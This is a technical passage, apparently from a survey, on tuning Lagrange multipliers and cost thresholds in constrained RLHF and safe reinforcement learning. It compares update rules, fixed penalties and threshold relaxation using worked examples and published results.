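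This prevents huge updates, but it can also prevent a constraint from getting enough weight. With two constraints, if one weight is near 0, the other can be no larger than the weight on the main objective. That corresponds to an ordinary multiplier of 1, but the two-response example needs 1.55 to meet a limit of −0.5. LACONIC's ceiling has a similar drawback.

The researchers also set the optimizer's momentum to 0.1. Momentum carries part of each update into the next ones, so a multiplier with high momentum can keep rising after the violation has ended. They found that such multipliers became "sticky", staying high too long after the policy had met the threshold. The sigmoid probably adds to this, since its slope is about 14 times smaller at an input of 4 than at 0, so a multiplier that has risen that far falls slowly. To measure violations, they used observed rewards instead of the value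 network's predictions, because early predictions were inaccurate and could move the multiplier in the wrong direction.

Safe RLHF (Dai et al.) updates the multiplier by adding $\alpha\lambda x$ to $\ln\lambda$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $x$ is the constraint violation. For small steps, this changes $\lambda$ by about $\alpha\lambda^2x$, so the effective step size grows with the square of the multiplier. With $\alpha=0.04$, the value used in the last two rounds, and a constant violation of 1, a multiplier that starts at 1 passes 5 after 21 updates and 100 after 27.

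Dai and colleagues limit the effect of a fast-growing multiplier by dividing the combined policy loss by $1+\lambda$, as Stooke and colleagues do. The cost's share of the total weight is then $u=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which can't exceed 1. Each update changes this share by about $\alpha u^2x$, so it moves smoothly even when $\lambda$ grows very fast. But the share moves about 30 times more slowly at $\lambda=0.1$ than at $\lambda=1$, so a multiplier that has shrunk during a long safe period will be slow to react if harmful responses reappear. Dai and colleagues started each round with a multiplier of 0.5 or 1, which avoids a slow start.

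Dai and colleagues' moving average of recent costs keeps one unusual batch from moving the multiplier far. It also delays the response to a real change, which makes oscillation more likely. An average over the last 21 batches, for example, is about 10 batches behind a steady trend. They used all these features on a 7-billion-parameter language model but didn't test them separately, so we can't tell from their results which ones kept training stable.

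### Optimistic updates

An optimistic update uses the latest change in the gradient to predict the next one. If $g_t$ is the current gradient, the update uses $2g_t-g_{t-1}$ in its place. For the multiplier, this gives

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+b\,(2x_t-x_{t-1})\big).$$

If the violation has just fallen from 1.0 to 0.6, the update uses 0.2, so the multiplier rises more slowly before the cost reaches the limit. While the multiplier stays above zero, these updates add up to the basic rule plus a proportional term with $K_P=b$. With a step size of 0.04, this raises the damping in the linear model from 0.1 to only 0.14.

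Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that an optimistic multiplier is not always enough if the policy uses ordinary updates. When the objective is $xy$, ordinary simultaneous updates spiral outwards. Making one player optimistic roughly cancels the outward movement and leaves a cycle, while making both optimistic makes the updates spiral inwards. This may be why methods that change only the multiplier's update lack a general guarantee for the last policy.

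ReLOAD applies optimistic updates to both the policy and the multiplier. It keeps a copy of the previous value network so that it can compute the old and new estimates on the same batch. Otherwise, differences between batches would look like changes in the gradient. In theory, the last policy converges, though the proof doesn't cover neural networks. On five simulated control tasks chosen because they caused oscillation, ReLOAD finished with a better balance of reward and constraint violations than the basic update or PID. In the walking task, the figure learned to move forward on its knees, which satisfied the height limit while still doing the task.

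Moskovitz and colleagues proposed trying ReLOAD on language models. The 2026 paper on last-iterate convergence develops a related method for RLHF. In each round, the method predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses the predicted policy to update the multiplier and the predicted multiplier to update the policy. If training could choose any probability distribution over responses, the last policy would converge to the best one. With a real network, the last policy is guaranteed only to be near the best one, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

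The proof for arbitrary distributions assumes that some policy exceeds every threshold by a margin, that rewards have a known maximum size, and that the reference model gives every response some probability. The suggested step sizes are small. With one constraint and scores between -10 and 10, a violation of 1 changes the multiplier by only 1/60. A short run might not get close to the solution, even though training would eventually converge.

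### Tightening the limit gradually

If the starting model is far above the limit, the basic update accumulates large violations before the policy has had time to respond. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, avoid this by starting from the current cost and moving the limit gradually to its final value $d$. If the cost starts at $c_0$ and isn't already changing, the temporary limit after $t$ updates is

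$$d+(c_0-d)(1+\rho t)e^{-\rho t},$$

where $\rho$ sets the speed. For a starting cost of 6, a final limit of 0 and $\rho=0.1$, the temporary limit is 2.4 after 20 updates and 0.2 after 50. It never goes below the final limit, unlike a cost that oscillates around it.

The other component of active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) is an observer, which estimates how much of the change in cost comes from influences other than the multiplier, such as noise and the policy's optimization for reward. The controller then adjusts the multiplier to cancel those influences. The full update is a PID rule applied to the distance from the temporary limit, plus a correction for the limit's acceleration. Once the temporary limit has reached $d$, the update is PID with a particular way of choosing the gains.

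Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on simulated vehicles. These are the average shares of training in which the cost exceeded the limit, for two of the four learning algorithms they tried:

| Algorithm and task | Basic update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing a box | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, reaching a goal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TD3, pushing a box | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3, reaching a goal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

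ADRC had fewer violations in every case, though only barely in the last. In a separate test with PPO on the goal task, removing the gradual limit raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, so the gradual limit accounts for much of the benefit. The method still needs tuning, since changing one of its gains from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%.

Most of these figures describe violations during training, which matter for a physical robot but much less for a language model that nobody uses until training is finished. Tests of finished policies on a simulated swimmer are more relevant. In those tests, policies trained with PPO violated the constraint 28% of the time under PID and 14% under ADRC. With a related algorithm, the rate was 38% under PID and 12% under ADRC. The experiments didn't include language models, but the gradual limit would be easy to add to RLHF because it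 changes only one number in the multiplier's update.

### Telling an infeasible threshold from a slow multiplier

When a run ends above its limit, either the multiplier needed more time or the limit was impossible to meet. Early in training, the logs look much the same in both cases, with a large violation and a steadily rising multiplier. Later, the violation shrinks as the multiplier rises if the run only needs more time, but levels off while the multiplier keeps climbing if the limit is infeasible.

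The two-response example shows both patterns, assuming the policy keeps up with the multiplier. No policy can meet a limit of −1.1. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier grows from about 7 after 500 updates to about 12 after 1,000, while the violation stays at 0.10. A limit of −0.9 is feasible, but with a step size of 0.001 the multiplier is only 1.2 after 1,000 updates, below the correct value of 2.47. The violation at that point is 0.72, much larger than with the infeasible limit, but it is still falling.

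| Violation | Multiplier | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks steadily | Rises more and more slowly | Step size too small or run too short |
| Levels off above zero | Keeps rising at a constant rate | Infeasible limit, or training can't find responses that meet it |
| Levels off above zero | Stays at its maximum | Ceiling too low, or infeasible limit |
| Changes sign repeatedly | Rises and falls a quarter-cycle later | Too little damping |
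| Stays below zero | Falls to zero | Limit has no effect |

These patterns apply to the basic update. With Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule, an infeasible limit makes the multiplier rise faster and faster, so the cost's share of the total weight is easier to interpret than the multiplier. That share approaches 1 while the violation stays the same.

The developer can often find out why a violation persists by briefly resuming training from a recent checkpoint with the multiplier fixed at, say, ten times its current value. If the violation falls well below its previous level, the multiplier was too low. If it hardly changes, more weight won't help, and the limit may be infeasible.

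Sampling can show, without any more training, that a limit is feasible. For each prompt, the developer generates many responses and picks the one with the lowest cost. Picking responses this way is a policy, so if its average cost on fresh samples is below the limit, the limit is feasible. Training may still have difficulty reaching the limit if low-cost responses are rare. If the average is above the limit, the result is inconclusive, because a larger sample might contain responses with lower costs. With several constraints, the selected responses have to meet all the limits together, since the safest response to a prompt may fail a limit on length or accuracy.

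A policy known to be below the limit also gives an upper bound on the right multiplier, which Du and colleagues use to cap theirs. Suppose a very cautious model is 2 points below the limit, and its objective (reward less KL penalty) is 6 points lower than the best policy could achieve without the limit. The right multiplier is then at most $6/2=3$. If the logged multiplier climbs to 10 and stays there while the policy still violates the limit, the limit is achievable, since the cautious model meets it, but training is failing to find policies that do. Raising the multiplier further is unlikely to help. Starting from the cautious model, or adding some of its responses to the training data, would be a better next step.

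## Whether a threshold does better than a fixed weight, and how exact it must be

Developers could avoid much of this trouble by choosing a fixed weight for each constrained score. A fixed weight can't oscillate, and offsets in the scores don't matter. In theory, developers lose nothing by doing this, because if some policy exceeds a threshold by a margin, fixing the weight at the value where the multiplier would have settled leads to the same policy as the threshold.

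Some methods already combine the two by computing a weight from a threshold and then keeping that weight fixed. Huang and colleagues train with the fixed weight, while LARA uses it to pick among finished responses. LARA can also steer generation one token at a time, but the weight is then only a heuristic and no longer guarantees that average cost stays within the limit.

### When the right weight gives the right policy

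The theory relies on the KL penalty to ensure that each weight has only one best policy. KL divergence is strictly convex, so an even mixture of two different policies has a lower divergence than the average of theirs. If two policies tied for best at some weight, their mixture would have the average of their scores but a penalty below the average of their penalties, so it would beat both.

Without the KL penalty, even the right weight can produce a policy that breaks the limit. In the example with two responses, the right weight for a cost limit of 0 is 1. Response A then scores $2-1=1$ and response B scores $0+1=1$, so every policy is equally good, including the one that always picks A and breaks the limit. At a weight of 0.99 the best policy always picks A, and at 1.01 it always picks B, so no weight singles out the even split that the limit requires. A weak KL penalty removes the tie,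 but the policy remains very sensitive to the weight. With $\beta=0.01$, it picks A 88% of the time at a weight of 0.99 and 12% of the time at 1.01.

Moskovitz and colleagues warn that training with the optimal multipliers held fixed may not converge to the solution, and suggest that this helps explain why their constrained methods beat PPO with fixed weights. The warning is correct for constrained reinforcement learning in general. But their PPO runs also had a KL penalty, which should prevent ties between policies, so the length of training and the choice of weights seem more likely to explain the gap.

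The theory can also fail when training can reach only some policies. Suppose policy X has reward 0 and cost 0, Y has reward 10 and cost 10, and Z has reward 4 and cost 5. With a cost limit of 5, Z is the best policy allowed. But Z beats X only if the weight on cost is below 0.8, and it beats Y only if the weight is above 1.2, so no fixed weight selects it. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties throughout deep learning, attributes the weaknesses of penalties to their solving a substitute for the constrained problem. It uses Lagrange multipliers to illustrate the alternative. But an adjustable multiplier wouldn't select Z either. It would hover around 1 while training switched between X and Y.

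A language model can in principle do better than Z by answering like X half the time and like Y the other half, which gives an average reward of 5 and an average cost of 5. Theories of RLHF assume that such mixtures are available.

### A fixed penalty that starts at a limit

Pandit and colleagues keep the limit but replace the adjustable multiplier with a constant. Leaving out the KL penalty, their Certifiable Safe RLHF maximises

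$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_0]-\lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-d,\;0\big),$$

with $\lambda=20$. When a batch's average cost is above the limit $d$, training lowers cost with a weight of 20. Otherwise it ignores cost.

The rectified penalty works over a much wider range of weights than an ordinary fixed weight does. In the two-response example, an ordinary weight of 20 would practically eliminate response A. With the same weight and a limit of 0, the rectified penalty leaves A at 50%, exactly as the constraint does. Below the limit the penalty is zero, so it doesn't push the policy to become any safer. Above the limit, an extra unit of cost improves the objective by at most 1 and incurs a penalty of 20. Any weight above 1 gives the same policy, while a weight of 0.5 is too weak and leaves A at 73%. The developer therefore needs only a weight larger than the right multiplier, and a known policy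 with cost below the limit provides an upper bound on that multiplier.

The penalty mostly speeds up the oscillation rather than removing it. In this example, the weight has to average about 1 to hold the policy at the limit, so the penalty would be active in roughly one batch in 20. Large training steps would move the policy well past the limit each time.

Pandit and colleagues prove that the violation is at most $\varepsilon$ if the weight $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value the reward can take. Their proof assumes that rewards are nonnegative. If rewards can also be negative, the weight has to be twice as large. With rewards between −10 and 10, a weight of 20 guarantees only that the average cost is at most 1 above the limit. Their cost model's scores run from 0 to 1, so any policy would meet that bound.

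Their limit is also puzzling. They list thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, and an average of numbers between 0 and 1 can't be negative, so the penalty would never switch off. They may have used Safe RLHF's sign convention, in which −0.5 means a limit of 0.5. But they report that a weight of 30 made every response safe and greatly reduced helpfulness. A penalty that switches off below the limit shouldn't do that, unless training keeps overshooting. Under either reading of the sign, the developer still has to choose a threshold.

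They list separating the effects of the penalty and the cost model as future work, but two tests in their appendices do much of this. They trained a policy with each combination of cost model and objective, and people judged each policy's responses to prompts from the paper's test set and to 200 adversarial prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe, own prompts | Safe and helpful, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench |
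|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrange multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Lagrange multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty did better with both cost models, especially the researchers' own. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, gave similar results on JailbreakBench. These results are good evidence that a large constant penalty can work at least as well as an adjustable multiplier. They don't show that the multiplier would have done worse at every limit, since a stricter limit would also have made the responses safer.

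SACPO, another method with a preset weight, trains for helpfulness and safety in separate steps. Du and colleagues point out that it needs the right multiplier in advance. In comparisons by human judges, Pandit and colleagues' model had a win rate over SACPO of 60% for helpfulness but only 52% for harmlessness.

### Why name a level instead of a weight

The main argument for thresholds is that they let people state what they want from the finished model. A customer or regulator could understand the requirement that at most 1% of answers fail a check. Nobody outside the project can judge whether a weight of 1.5 on that check is acceptable, and the developers can't tell before training what failure rate it will produce.

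The strength of this argument depends on the threshold's unit. It is convincing for failure rates and token counts, and for a cost limit of zero if the zero was set correctly using safety labels. It is barely convincing for Du and colleagues' limit of 1.495, which they chose by trying several values, as they would have chosen a weight.

The other argument for a threshold is that the right weight changes as the model does. In the two-response example, suppose a round of training produces a safer reference model, which picks response A 20% of the time instead of 50%. With a limit of 0, the right multiplier falls from 1 to 0.31. If the developer keeps the weight at 1, the new policy also picks A only 20% of the time, and its reward less the KL penalty is 0.40, compared with 0.78 under the limit. The limit prevents this loss even if nobody notices that the reference model has changed.

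Dai and colleagues write that the model was already safe enough by the last round of Safe RLHF, so training mostly maintained its harmlessness instead of pushing it further. A developer with fixed weights would have had to choose a new weight for each round.

### Safe RLHF against seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues also compared Safe RLHF with fixed weights. They trained models to maximise $r-\nu c$, with $\nu$ set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of Alpaca-7B, the starting model, for helpfulness and harmlessness. Weights of 0.5 and below, and of 5 and above, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced improvements, but these were still smaller than Safe RLHF's.

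If both methods had converged on the same objective, some fixed weight should have matched Safe RLHF. It could be one the paper didn't test, such as 1.5. But the paper also draws a curve through the fixed-weight results, and if Safe RLHF lies beyond it, as the paper's conclusion implies, an intermediate weight probably wouldn't have closed the gap. The difference may instead come from how the weight changes during training. Safe RLHF puts more weight on harm when the average cost is too high and less once it has fallen, so a short run can spend more of its steps on whatever still needs improving. The two methods may also have had different KL penalties, since Safe RLHF's grows with the multiplier.

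The most informative run would have fixed the weight from the start at the value where Safe RLHF's multiplier settled. Dai and colleagues also compare the fixed weights with Safe RLHF at only one cost limit, and they mention no repeated runs for this comparison. If each result comes from a single run, some of the differences could be due to chance.

Fixed weights did better in two other experiments. Huang and colleagues' models, trained with fixed weights, were safer than the released Safe RLHF model at any given level of helpfulness. In Du and colleagues' tests, a fixed multiplier of 3 gave both a lower cost and a higher reward than the adjusted multiplier did at their chosen limit. Neither comparison is clean, because Huang and colleagues also changed the training algorithm and Du and colleagues' adjusted runs lasted only 20 steps. For language models, then, there is little evidence that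 adjusting the weight improves the final model, and the case for thresholds rests more on convenience and control.

### What a small error in the threshold costs

Moskovitz and colleagues tried moving both of ξ-PPO's thresholds 10% below and 10% above the proxy points, and either change lowered the final evaluation score. With the lower thresholds, the evaluation score rose faster at first. The policy reached its targets early and could start moving back towards the reference model, but the score then levelled off too low. With the higher thresholds, training neglected the KL objective and pushed the reward model scores past the point where they stopped tracking quality.

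A 10% change in the threshold can be a large part of the improvement from training. If training raised METEOR from 0.15 to 0.23, lowering the threshold by 0.023 would give up 29% of the improvement. On Gao and colleagues' curve, stopping at 71% of the best distance loses about 5% of the maximum gain in quality, and stopping at 90% loses only 0.5%. So an error of a few percent of the improvement would probably do little harm.

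Changing a learned score's threshold by 10% has no fixed meaning, because the size of the change depends on where the score's zero is. Ten percent of a cost limit of −3 is 0.3. If the cost model added 100 to every score, the same limit would be 97, and 10% of it would be 9.7. Developers who want to test their own thresholds should vary them by a share of the improvement over the reference model, or by a share of the spread in scores within each prompt.

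Du and colleagues' runs were far too noisy to tell a limit of 1.495 on the unified cost model from one of 1.5, so the 5.7-point higher average reward at 1.5 doesn't show that the limit must be that precise. The program estimated average cost from the latest 128 responses. If individual costs have a standard deviation of 5, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.44, nearly 90 times the difference between the limits.

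The rewards also rise faster as the limit loosens, whereas on the best possible trade-off curve each further point of permitted cost should gain less than the one before. By the v1.0 models' scores, loosening the limit from 1.4 to 1.495 gained 0.4 points of reward per point of cost, the next step gained 3.8, and the last gained 5.4. These scores are not the ones that training used, and they leave out the KL penalty, so they need not follow the expected pattern exactly. Still, a reversal this large suggests that most of these policies were far from the best available at their cost. The table therefore gives little guidance on how precisely to set a limit.

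### Trade-off curves for eight robot tasks

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of how a limit's value matters. It uses eight simulated robot tasks from a standard benchmark. In four of them (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), a small robot moves around a plane and has to avoid certain areas or objects. In the other four (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant), a simulated body has to run as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit.

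For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They plotted the average return (total reward) against the average cost over the last 5% of training. They then tried three ways of meeting each of two cost limits: a fixed multiplier read off the curve, the basic update, and a PID rule with its derivative term set to zero. They used ten random seeds throughout, for a total of 2,480 runs.

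The slope of a curve is the return the robot gains when the limit allows one more unit of cost. On Circle, the slope is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it, so tightening the limit from 150 to 100 would reduce return only slightly, while tightening it from 20 to 10 would reduce it a lot. On Button, the slope is about the same everywhere. On Hopper, it is steep up to 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. An ideal curve would not steepen again, because picking at random between two policies at the start of each run gives an average cost and return on the straight line between their two points. The second steep stretch is therefore probably due to imperfect training.

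The results for Goal show how misleading a single limit can be:

| Method | Return, limit 10 | Cost, limit 10 | Return, limit 25 | Cost, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier from the curve | 5.80 | 8.49 | 23.80 | 25.48 |
| Basic update | 6.62 | 9.06 | 22.83 | 25.52 |
| PID | 22.34 | 27.47 | 24.73 | 30.84 |

At a limit of 10, PID had by far the highest return, but its average cost was almost three times the limit. Its policy was close to those that the other methods found at a limit of 25, and slightly worse than the fixed multiplier's, with a lower return and a higher cost. PID had therefore reached a different point on the same trade-off curve as the other methods.

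No method was best in all 16 combinations of task and limit. Among the methods whose average cost met the limit, the basic update had the highest return in seven combinations, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining combination, Goal with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit.

The study also provides some evidence that thresholds are easier to hit with an adjustable multiplier. The average cost exceeded the limit in four of the 16 cases with the basic update, never by more than 2.75, and in seven cases with a fixed multiplier. Some of the fixed multiplier's misses were large. Its average cost was 506 on Ant, where the limit was 400, and 4.75 on Circle, where the limit was 25, which is safe but far stricter than intended. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of these misses to the smoothing they applied to the curves before choosing the multipliers, so a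 finer search would probably have done better. PID also exceeded the limit in seven cases, but they tried only one setting of it.

Individual runs varied a good deal. On Goal with a limit of 10, the basic update's cost averaged 9.06, with a standard deviation of 2.46 between seeds. If the costs were normally distributed, about a third of single runs would break the limit. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether people should train with a stricter limit than they need, as Chittepu and colleagues do in their high-confidence method. When runs vary by several units of cost, there is little point in specifying a limit to a tenth of a unit.

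These tasks are very different from writing text, and a preliminary test with another learning algorithm produced different curves even on the same tasks. The general finding most likely to carry over is that the same change in a limit can barely lower the reward in one region and lower it greatly in another.

### Choosing a limit from its price

Spoor and colleagues recommend that researchers test new methods at limits from both steep and flat regions of the curve, such as 15 and 40 for Goal. A developer can use the same kind of curve to choose a limit. Its slope is the amount of the main score that the developer gives up for each unit of tightening.

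On Goal, the basic update's results at the two limits differ by 16.2 in return and 16.5 in cost, so each unit of cost avoided in that range took away about one unit of return. Between the basic update's result at limit 25 and PID's, which had a higher cost, the price was only about 0.36. Someone willing to give up half a unit of return to avoid a unit of cost would set the limit near 25. (The multipliers themselves don't give the price here, because Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost's gradient to match the reward's.)

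Most developers can't train a language model 250 times to draw one curve. With a KL penalty, they can instead estimate the curve from the reference model's responses, using Huang and colleagues' dual function. The multiplier is then the rate at which the main score less the KL penalty falls as the limit is tightened. Developers can check the estimate by training two or three models near the chosen limit.

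In the two-response example, a developer willing to give up at most 1.5 points of the objective for each one-point reduction in cost would look for the limit where the multiplier is 1.5. At that multiplier the policy picks A 27% of the time, so the limit is −0.46.

Choosing a limit this way gives the same policy as a fixed weight of 1.5 until something changes. Suppose again that the reference model becomes safer and picks A 20% of the time. If the developer keeps the limit at −0.46, the policy still picks A 27% of the time, and the weight needed to meet the limit falls to 0.81. If the developer keeps the weight at 1.5, the policy picks A only 8% of the time and the average cost falls to −0.83. If −0.46 was a requirement, the developer should keep the limit. If it was simply the point where more safety would have sacrificed too much of the rest of the objective, keeping the weight makes more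 sense, because the same gain in safety now sacrifices less.

A trade-off measured in reward-model points is hard to judge by itself. Developers can make it concrete by having people compare responses from policies on either side of a proposed limit. They might find, for instance, that tightening the limit prevents 5 harmful responses in 1,000 and makes 40 others noticeably less helpful.

### Letting training relax the limit

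Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, build this choice into training. The developer states an ideal limit and a relaxation cost, which says how bad it is to exceed that limit by a given amount. Training then looks for the policy and the amount of relaxation together. For a single cost limit $d$, with a KL penalty added to suit language models, the problem is

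$$\max_{\pi,\;\xi\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_0]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-h(\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le d+\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is the relaxation and $h$ is its cost. In the Lagrangian, $\xi$ appears only in the terms $-h(\xi)+\lambda\xi$. If the limit ends up relaxed, the slope of these terms must be zero, so

$$h'(\xi)=\lambda.$$

The limit loosens until the cost of relaxing it a little further equals the price of keeping it where it is.

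In the two-response example with an ideal limit of −0.5 and $h(\xi)=2\xi^2$, enforcing the limit strictly would require a multiplier of 1.55. With relaxation, training settles at $\xi=0.3$, which loosens the limit to −0.2. The policy then picks A 40% of the time, and the multiplier is $h'(0.3)=4\times0.3=1.2$.

The method also works when a limit is impossible to meet. With the same relaxation cost, it moves an infeasible limit of −1.1 to about −0.65, and the multiplier settles at 1.78 instead of growing without bound. This would help a developer who has to guess what a model can achieve, as Girgis and colleagues did when they set different correctness thresholds for models of different sizes.

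The developer still has to choose $h$, which again means choosing how heavily to penalize violations. If $h(\xi)=20\xi$, the best relaxation for any policy is exactly the amount by which its expected cost exceeds $d$, so the objective loses $20\max(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-d,0)$, which is Pandit and colleagues' penalty. A linear $h$ penalizes every unit of violation equally, while a quadratic $h$ penalizes small violations lightly and each additional unit more heavily.

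Relaxation suits targets such as answer length, where a small miss does little harm. It would let training exceed a limit on dangerous responses whenever the gain in helpfulness was large enough. A developer can allow relaxation for some constraints and fix $\xi$ at zero for the rest.
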